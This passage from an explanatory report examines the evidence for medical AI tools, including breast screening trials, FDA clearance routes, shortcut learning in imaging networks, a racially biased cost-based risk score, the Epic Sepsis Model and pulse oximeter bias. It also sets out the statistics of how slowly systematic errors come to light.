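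Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" and 12% fewer interval cancers in the MASAI trial, 82 with AI support against 93 without. The counts are correct, but they do not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women.

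The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which appear between rounds. In the AI group, that was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55). If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between rounds. Chance could explain part of that gap. The rest would be cancers that would have surfaced later, which may be better to find early, or cancers that would never have caused trouble, which would be treated needlessly. Sánchez notes that MASAI measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The next screening round should help distinguish the two, because if the extra cancers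 were early finds, radiologists should then find fewer in the AI group.

### PRAIM, a larger study without randomisation

The German PRAIM study covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use a program called Vara MG. The program tagged examinations it rated as very unlikely to show cancer. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the program rated it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to take a second look. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the program.

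Because radiologists chose when to use AI, the two groups differed. The program had tagged 59% of examinations in the AI group as normal, compared with 53% in the other group, so the AI group had a larger share of easy cases. To correct for this, the researchers used each examination's radiologists and tag to estimate how likely it was to end up in the AI group, then gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. After this adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

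The adjustment makes a big difference. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, an increase of about 8%. Raw recall rates were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, but the adjusted rates were nearly equal. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method on a comparison where AI should have had no effect and found a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so bias could still account for much of the result.

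The alerts give more direct evidence, because radiologists had already judged these examinations normal when the alert appeared. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the women whose alerts they accepted had cancer. The second radiologist would have caught some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in the AI group among examinations that the program had tagged as normal.

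More than half of the additional cancers in the adjusted figures were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, but the confidence interval includes no change. Because the study did not report on interval cancers, it provides less evidence than MASAI about whether women benefit. Its results do make it plausible that detection can rise with different software, 119 radiologists and scanners from five manufacturers.

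### Why most devices reach the market without a trial

Few AI devices have evidence like this. Lunde found 34 registered trials for 1,357 devices. Most were small, with 25 enrolling 500 patients or fewer, and companies sponsored 32 of them. In 28 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure, and only three trials measured patient outcomes. Lunde's table lists four of the 34 as retrospective, so the number of prospective trials may be 30.

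The count almost certainly leaves out MASAI, although Transpara has FDA authorisation. Lunde found trials through links in FDA documents, and none of the 34 is listed as taking place in a single country outside the United States. The total can therefore leave out good trials by foreign researchers.

Most makers can avoid a trial by using the US 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and the new one must be as safe and effective as the old. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of 691 AI devices listed by 2023 were cleared through this route and that a randomised trial was reported for six. Makers can sometimes skip clinical data altogether. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence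 Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found no reported clinical testing for 22.8% of devices and only a retrospective analysis for 68.6%.

There is a reasonable case for this route. A radiologist can check by hand a program that measures the angle of a bone on an X-ray, and a randomised trial would add little to a comparison on stored images. Trials are also slow. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. Lunde acknowledges that software may be out of date by the time a trial ends. If every maker had to run a trial, small companies would drop out, and patients would wait years for tools that mostly do what their predicates do. Lunde also notes that the FDA does some monitoring out of public view, so a lack of published trials does not prove poor oversight.

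The argument is weaker for opaque systems that make harder judgements, because two networks with the same sensitivity can miss different patients. Equivalence to a predicate is also weak evidence of benefit if nobody ever tested whether the predicate helped anyone. Small losses can also add up: if each new product could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, the fifth successor could be ten points less sensitive than the original. It would make sense to keep the 510(k) route for software whose output a doctor can easily check, and to ask for a trial where software replaces a reader, as it did for most women in MASAI's AI group.

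### Staged release

Between silent running and full use, a hospital or regulator can let a system affect care under close supervision and relax the supervision as results come in. Suppose a regulator lets an AI write acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample. The regulator could also restrict the AI to a short list of creams to limit the harm from mistakes.

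These numbers are enough to catch common errors. If the AI prescribed wrongly for 1 patient in 100, the chance of at least one such error would be 63% among the first 100 patients and 99% among the first 500. For an error that affects 1 patient in 1,000, the chances are 10% and 39%. With 1,000 patients a week and a physician checking 50, the rarer error would happen about once a week but appear in the weekly sample only about once in 20 weeks, and the physician would still have to recognise it.

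The United Kingdom has a proposal for staged authorisation, and Lunde suggests stages for all AI devices. Makers would test on varied stored data before clearance, run a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and then run an outcome trial of at least 2,000. That minimum of 2,000 looks too low for many uses. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to about 6.5%, which would be a remarkably large effect for a sepsis alert. In breast screening, 2,000 women would include only about a dozen with cancer.

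### What a large trial still misses

Even MASAI is small for studying rare cancers. Its AI group had about 420 cancers, including those found between screening rounds. A type that makes up 1 in 200 breast cancers would have appeared about twice, so the software could miss it every time without visibly changing the results. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup. They say this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the rate of screen-detected cancers in their silent run, it would take 19,000 to 25,000.

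Results from one country may not apply to another. MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, but most American clinics use one, so its results cannot show whether adding the software would help them. Scanners and thresholds also differ. The London sites had to reset their thresholds even though the system had done well on older images from the same two services.

The software also changes. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports that MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, but a hospital that buys the program may get a later version. Buyers often cannot tell which version a study tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers software for eye images, found that only 35 of 131 studies reported the version. A hospital can at least run the new version silently beside the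 old one and compare them on the same patients. The four health systems in the Epic study did something similar after they switched, keeping version 1 running in the background while version 2 sent the alerts.

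## Systematic errors that a good average score hides

Software that missed every case of one rare type of breast cancer could still do well in a trial as large as MASAI. This would be a systematic error, which recurs whenever a certain kind of case appears, unlike random errors, which follow no such pattern. Suppose systems A and B each find 92% of cancers overall. System A finds 92% of every type, while system B finds 95% of the common types but only 35% of a type that makes up one cancer in 20. A woman with the rare type is far worse off with system B, and a repeat scan will probably not help her.

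Drift is a change over time in patients, equipment or practice that alters how well an unchanged system performs. A systematic error can be present from the first day, though the two can overlap, for example if a hospital buys a new scanner and the software then fails on all the scanner's images. Misuse is a fault in how people use the system, such as running software made for adults on children. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) argue for tracing each of these separately, because staff may catch a wrong output before it does harm, and a correct output can still do harm if it sends more patients for tests than the hospital can handle.

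### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained an image network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from both hospitals combined, but only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH when the team scored each hospital separately.

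The pooled score was higher because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). At those rates, nearly three in four of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A network that can tell the hospitals apart can rank these pairs correctly without detecting pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861, but knowing the hospital doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which patients there have pneumonia.

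Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from both hospitals. The metal markers technicians use to show left and right revealed the hospital, but most regions of the image were enough to identify it without them.

To test whether the pneumonia detector exploited this, the team built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. The team then tested each detector on images from Indiana, which had not been used in training.

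| Pneumonia rate in the data | AUROC at the two training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 1%, NIH 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a patient's hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the detectors did better at the training hospitals but no better in Indiana. They may have done worse there, but this is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana patients had pneumonia.

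The outside test also exposed the problem in the original detector, whose AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. Detectors trained only on NIH or Mount Sinai images scored lower there, at 0.725 and 0.756 respectively. Pooling the data had made the 0.931 score misleading, though it had not obviously made the detector worse.

A system built for a single hospital can have the same fault. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

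### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

A test set can also hide an error by mixing easy and hard cases under one label. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network trained on the same NIH images to detect 14 conditions. One was pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published result for this type of model.

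A radiologist on the team looked through the network's mistakes and saw that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The dataset did not record drains, so he labelled every pneumothorax in the test set himself. Four in five had one. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. (With those proportions and a common set of healthy images, the overall figure should be about 0.91. The paper does not explain the difference.)

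The network was therefore weakest on the patients who needed it most. Someone with a drain has already been diagnosed and is being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The network probably used the drain as a shortcut, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small untreated collapses are also hard for radiologists to see, so part of the gap may exist because those cases are harder.

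A model can perform poorly on a hidden subgroup without relying on a shortcut. In an experiment on everyday photographs, removing three-quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on dolphins but only 4 on marine mammals as a whole. Poor labels can have a similar effect. A network that sorted bone and joint X-rays into normal and abnormal had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for worn joints, even though these were the largest group of abnormal images. The original labels had marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal. The AUROC for metal implants, a much smaller group that is easy to see, was 0.98.

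Breaking results down by age, sex or hospital would not have revealed the problem with drains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) calls these breakdowns the standard approach but notes that they cannot detect failures tied to something the records leave out. Software can sometimes suggest these unrecorded groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a program to cluster the pneumothorax images by how the network represented them. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error cluster, compared with 84% in a low-error one. The same method found nothing useful in the bone and joint X-rays.

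### Why an outside test can miss a shared shortcut

External validation exposes a shortcut only if the link between the shortcut and the disease is weaker at the new hospital. The Indiana test worked because knowing whether an image resembles those from Mount Sinai or NIH doesn't help detect disease in Indiana. The link between chest drains and collapsed lungs holds at most hospitals, because doctors treat the condition the same way. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes another team's detector that had an AUROC of 0.92, and about half of its pneumothorax images also showed drains.

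Measured sensitivity depends on the mix of cases, as it does with large and small tumours. If a detector finds 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 60% of those without, two hospitals where 80% of the cases have drains will both measure a sensitivity of 88%, which looks like good evidence that the detector works elsewhere. If only half the cases at the second hospital have drains, sensitivity there will be about 78%, and the testers may attribute the drop to ordinary differences between patients. In an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet, sensitivity will be 60%.

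Zech and colleagues warned of this in 2018, and gave portable scanners as another example. Because most hospitals use them for the sickest patients, a pneumonia detector that relied on recognizing their images might do well everywhere and still add little to what the doctor already knows.

Testers who know about a shared shortcut can control for it by testing on patients in whom it is absent. The supine X-ray study excluded all images with drains and still reported AUROCs above 0.94. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues later tested a more comprehensively trained network, which had an AUROC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and did not fall below its overall score by more than a preset margin in any subgroup they examined. The weakness is therefore not inevitable, although the result does not cover subgroups that nobody thought to check.

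Some newer evaluations report results separately for images with and without medical devices, so a buyer can see whether performance differs. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, one version of the software found 100% of lung opacities on images with devices and 96.7% on images without. Radiologists working alone did worse on images with devices, finding 78.4% compared with 90.2% on images without. The small difference for the software may be due to chance or to larger opacities in sicker patients.

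### When cost stands in for illness

A system can also predict its label well when the label is the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes of extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The score was meant to identify people with serious health needs, not to diagnose a disease. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider everyone in the top 45%.

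The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and by that measure it treated Black and White patients almost equally. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The maker had also left race out of the inputs.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with health records instead. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Their care cost about $1,800 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they faced more barriers to care and trusted it less. An accurate forecast of cost therefore underestimated how sick they were. If the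 programme had selected equally sick patients of both races, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those chosen automatically instead of 17.7%.

The researchers found this error because they had the scores, the inputs, the prediction target and an independent measure of health. Testing the score against costs at another hospital would probably not have revealed it, because that hospital's costs would reflect similar barriers. Doctors did little to correct the error. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

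To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same inputs, again without race, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
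| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A model trained to predict illness captured less of the cost and more of the illness. The maker repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to develop a prediction target that combined health and cost. The new target reduced by 84% the excess chronic illness among Black patients compared with White patients with the same score.

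In diagnosis, the nearest equivalent is a flawed reference standard, such as Sepsis-3 labels that leave out sepsis nobody recognised. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, a model trained on those labels may learn to miss it more often in that group too.

### Whether training can remove a shortcut

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can try to stop a network from using it. One approach is feature disentanglement. An image network turns a picture into a list of numbers and computes its diagnosis from that list. Disentanglement splits the list into one part for the disease and one for the shortcut, and trains the network to minimise

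prediction error + λ × dependence between the two parts

where λ sets how heavily to penalise any overlap. If this works, the part used for diagnosis carries no information about the shortcut.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several versions of this method. In one experiment, networks had to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The researchers selected the training images so that 95% showed either a man with fluid or a woman without it. They tested the networks on the dataset's usual test images and on a set in which the link between sex and fluid was reversed.

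| Training method | AUROC, usual test images | AUROC, link reversed | Accuracy of guessing sex from the disease part | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |

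Distance correlation and mutual information are two measures of dependence. Rebalancing shows the network rare combinations, such as women with fluid, more often. With ordinary training, the network did worse than chance when the link between sex and fluid was reversed. Rebalancing fixed most of that, although the disease part still contained some information about sex. On eye scans with an artificial shortcut, combining rebalancing with distance correlation helped more, raising the AUROC on the reversed set from 0.90 to 0.98.

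The best methods did not reduce accuracy on the usual test images, and in the chest X-ray experiment they improved it. Another version, based on maximum mean discrepancy, lowered the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.74. But a shortcut helps most on data that keeps the 95% link from training, and none of the test sets did, so the benchmark cannot show how much accuracy a network loses on such data when it stops using the shortcut. The pneumonia experiment suggests that the loss can be large. At its own hospitals, the detector trained on balanced data scored 0.739, compared with 0.899 for the one trained on the most lopsided data, so a developer who tested only at those hospitals would have wrongly chosen the second.

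These methods also require someone to know the shortcut and label it in the training images. Müller and Berens tested one known shortcut at a time and warn that a network may switch to another when it can no longer use the first. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that training methods that protect the worst-served group have a similar limitation, because the records needed to define the groups are often missing.

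In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh tried to reduce the need for labels. They trained a "teacher" network on a small set of images chosen to exclude the shortcut. They then trained a second network on the full data and penalised it when its predictions, including those read from its intermediate layers, differed from the teacher's. In many cases the second network did about as well as one trained on unbiased data. But people still have to choose the clean images, and those could also contain a shortcut that nobody suspects.

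No method of this kind would have fixed the risk score that predicted cost, because its inputs already excluded race and the error came from using cost as the target.

### A system that is more accurate because it uses ancestry

A shortcut is harder to judge when the feature it relies on really is linked to the disease. Image networks can pick up information about a patient's background that radiologists cannot see. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and got AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on data from other hospitals. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave only 0.55. The networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays, and no single region or feature explained the result.

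Networks may not be able to predict race from every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound and did not generalize well between institutions. They seemed to rely on other traits that differed between the groups. Gichoya and colleagues stress that race is a social category and a poor guide to genetic ancestry. A network that can predict race when trained to do so does not necessarily use race when looking for disease.

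Suppose, however, that a system does infer ancestry, and that a disease affects 4% of group A and 1% of group B. Each group has 10,000 patients. A faint mark on the scan appears in half of the patients with the disease and a tenth of those without it. The system flags anyone whose risk is above 10%. Patients with the mark have a 17% risk in group A and a 5% risk in group B. If the system ignored ancestry, it would estimate their risk at 11% in both groups.

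| | Uses ancestry | Ignores ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all patients | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| AUROC within each group | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ill patients flagged, group A | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Ill patients flagged, group B | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 960 | 1,950 |

Using ancestry raises the overall AUROC and halves the false alarms, and every predicted risk is correct. The system is more accurate on average, but it misses every ill patient in group B, which is a systematic error by the definition used here. As with the pneumonia detector, the gain in AUROC comes entirely from comparing patients in different groups.

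This doesn't mean developers should always remove ancestry. Doctors use age in much the same way. In this example, flagging group B finds 50 more cases but causes about 990 more false alarms. That may be a bad trade if the follow-up test is a risky biopsy, but it is probably a good one if the test is a cheap blood test. Boland and colleagues note that disentanglement assumes the removed feature is irrelevant to the task, but ancestry is relevant here. A hospital could keep the more accurate risk estimates and lower the threshold for group B, but it would then have to decide openly how many false alarms to accept in each group.

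All of this assumes that the 4% and 1% are true rates of disease. If doctors test group B less often, some of its cases will be missing from the records, and the system will learn to underestimate that group's risk. Its predictions would still match the records in both groups, as the cost predictions did, so to detect the error the hospital would need a reference standard that does not depend on who received care.

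## Why systematic errors surface late

Health systems were already using the risk score that used cost as a measure of illness when Obermeyer and colleagues found the error. The detection time of an error runs from a system's first use with that error until someone who can act on it recognises it. This could be, for example, the maker, a regulator or the head of the department that uses the system. A recall may come much later, because a maker can know about a fault for months before it withdraws a product.

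### Where the time goes

Suppose a hospital's chest X-ray software often misses small tumours behind the heart. Few patients have one, so it takes time for the hospital to see enough cases. Each miss also takes time to emerge, because a patient whom the software has cleared has no reason to return until the tumour causes symptoms. When a doctor does diagnose the cancer, perhaps at another hospital, somebody has to link it to the old X-ray and the software's result. One miss looks like bad luck, so somebody also has to collect several and notice that the tumours were all in the same place. That person then has to convince a maker or manager who can point to a study in which the software had a sensitivity of 92%.

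How long each step takes depends on the disease. Sepsis becomes apparent within hours or days, a breast cancer missed at screening may take two years, and nobody can fully check a ten-year forecast of heart disease for ten years. If ten hospitals pooled their data, they would collect enough cases in a tenth of the time, but they would still wait just as long for each patient's outcome.

A model's outputs often aren't linked to patients' outcomes because nobody has the job of linking them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin observe that retrospective audits commonly stop at the model's output or the doctor's decision, without checking what happened to the patient.

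### Why misses stay hidden

False alarms are discovered sooner than missed cancers. If the software flags a healthy woman's mammogram, she returns for more images or a biopsy, and the radiologist learns within weeks that the flag was wrong. But if the software clears a woman who has cancer, she goes home, and the hospital's records show a normal result.

A hospital that follows up only flagged patients will measure a sensitivity of 100%, however many cases the system misses, because every case it knows about is one the system flagged. If the hospital learns of a share *f* of the misses, a system with true sensitivity *s* will appear to have a sensitivity of

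*s* / (*s* + *f*(1 − *s*))

With a true sensitivity of 60% and half the misses found, the result is 75%.

With the Epic Sepsis Model, a surge in alerts was easier to notice than missed cases. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 American hospitals even though cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Nurses had to answer those alerts and could hardly overlook the increase. In Houston, 3,180 emergency visits in 2023 involved sepsis but no alert, as *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports. To find them, the researchers had to apply a definition of sepsis to the records of 145,885 visits.

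A model's misses also go unnoticed when patients receive good care anyway. In a University of Michigan study, Epic's sepsis model failed to flag 1,709 patients with sepsis, but 60% of them still received antibiotics in time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Those patients' doctors had no particular reason to ask why the model had not issued an alert.

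### How long one site would wait

Suppose a site screens 50,000 people a year and 1% of them, or 500, have the disease. One in 20 of these cases, or 25 a year, is a subtype that the system catches 60% of the time, compared with 90% for the rest. Overall sensitivity is then 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%.

Assume for now that the site learns every patient's true diagnosis at once. It expects a sensitivity of 90% and tests whether the real figure is lower. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (a one-sided 5% test) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real shortfall (80% power). If *p*₀ is the expected sensitivity and *p*₁ the true one, the number of cases it needs is about

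*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal curve for 5% and 80%. For overall sensitivity this gives

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.319) / 0.015]² ≈ 2,600

At 500 cases a year, that takes about five years. The faulty subtype adds only seven or eight misses a year to the 50 the site expects anyway, and chance alone typically moves the yearly count by about seven in either direction.

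The formula gives nine cases for the subtype alone, but it is unreliable for such small numbers, so it is better to calculate the probabilities directly. If the site examines 13 cases and raises the alarm when the system has missed four or more, a system with 90% sensitivity would trigger the alarm 3% of the time, and one with 60% sensitivity would trigger it 83% of the time. With 12 cases, the 83% falls to 77%, just short of the target. Collecting 13 cases takes about six months.

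A site can use the quicker test only if it already suspects this subtype. Otherwise, it could test 20 groups of the same size, using a stricter rule for each to keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%. It would need 24 cases per group, which would take about a year to collect. That is still much faster than watching the average, but somebody has to record which group each case belongs to, and nobody had done so for the chest drains.

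Real sites also lose track of patients. The table shows what happens if the site never hears about half of the misses.

| | Subtype, all misses found | Subtype, half found | All cases, all misses found | All cases, half found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases per year | 25 | 20 | 500 | 471 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 75% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| Cases needed to show a shortfall from 90% | 13 | 40 | 2,600 | no number is enough |
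| Time needed | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years | never |

In the last column, the system appears better than the site expected, so more data would only make the site more confident. If the site knew it was losing exactly half the misses, it could compare the 93.9% with the 94.7% that a sound system would show. That comparison would need about 4,600 confirmed cases, which would take nearly ten years to collect.

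If the misses that the site does learn about also take a year to surface, the subtype test takes three years instead of two, even though the error is the same size as in the six-month case.

### The Epic Sepsis Model from 2018 to 2026

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis prediction model on about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it in 2018. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Payments from Epic may have helped it spread. A STAT News investigation found that the company had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms and making other upgrades, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic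 replied that the program required a sepsis model, but not necessarily Epic's.

Karandeep Singh chaired a committee overseeing machine learning in the health system of the University of Michigan, which had a licence for Epic's sepsis prediction model. He became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how well their tools worked. His team's study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, appeared in June 2021 and covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model sent alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

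Very little of the delay came from waiting for cases. Michigan had about 240 cases of sepsis a month, and 100 would have been enough to estimate the AUROC to within about 0.06 and so distinguish 0.63 from 0.76. The hospital also had the scores and outcomes in its own records. But 20 months passed between the last patient in the study and its publication, and many other hospitals had published nothing. Yet employees of several large health systems told STAT that the model routinely failed to identify sepsis in advance and often raised false alarms.

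A hospital could also have compared scores with outcomes and found nothing wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores that came after the clinician had acted. A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital shows how much such timing can affect measured accuracy. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the AUROC was 0.87 using scores from the whole stay, 0.62 using only those from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.53 using only those from before the first blood culture order.

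Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and ignored the tuning hospitals do before they switch the model on. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases and left the AUROC unchanged.

Epic also made a stronger argument, citing hospitals where fewer patients had died of sepsis after adopting the model. MetroHealth in Cleveland reported that emergency patients whose doctors could see the warnings got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients under usual care. A model can rank patients poorly overall and still help a hospital that organises a good response to its alerts. A comparison of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital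 factors*, found that version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and other serious illnesses were more common. Both sides could therefore cite real results, which made it easier for each hospital to assume that the criticism applied to other hospitals.

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version adopted the Sepsis-3 definition. Epic may already have recognised at least some of the faults when it started. Detection would then have taken roughly two to three years, depending on whether it is dated from Epic's recognition or the researchers'.

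Hospitals kept using version 1 after its problems were recognised. Harris Health in Houston switched it on in December 2022, 18 months after the Michigan study and after version 2 had come out. Over the next year, the model's alerts caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within the six-hour window that Epic recommends, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Dutta and colleagues report that, by Epic's count, 125 organisations were still using version 1 in May 2025 and 78 were using version 2. By August, 95 were using version 2, but more than 100 were still using version 1.

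In a 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues compared versions 1 and 2 directly. With both versions set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients version 2 flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. Each health system had already tuned version 2 on its own patients, so an organisation that skips this step may gain less.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each the finger absorbs. Many oximeters read too high in people with darker skin, so a patient can be dangerously short of oxygen while the display looks normal.

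Hospitals began using pulse oximeters widely in the 1980s, and *Undiagnosed and Undertreated* traces a report of lower accuracy in darker skin to 1987. Tobin and Jubran (2022), in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, recall their own 1990 study of patients on ventilators. When the reading was kept at 92%, 91.7% of White patients had a safe level of oxygen, but only half of Black patients did. They recommended that makers collect data from Black patients and recalibrate the devices, but thirty-one years later they knew of none that had tried.

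The US regulator, the FDA, first warned about the problem in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. The warning came after a large study in intensive care found that oximeters missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* summarises that study. The FDA's draft guideline, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), responds to concerns about skin pigment with recommendations for testing new devices. The error is still turning up in new places, including sleep studies, where doctors often count a pause in breathing only if the oxygen reading drops. This method identified about 20% fewer breathing events in Black than in White participants, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026).

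Nearly all of this delay came after researchers had recognised the pattern. They could check an oximeter against arterial blood from the same patient within minutes, without waiting for the disease or searching old records. In ordinary care, however, a reassuring reading is a reason not to take blood, so the patients with the most misleading readings were among the least likely to have them checked.

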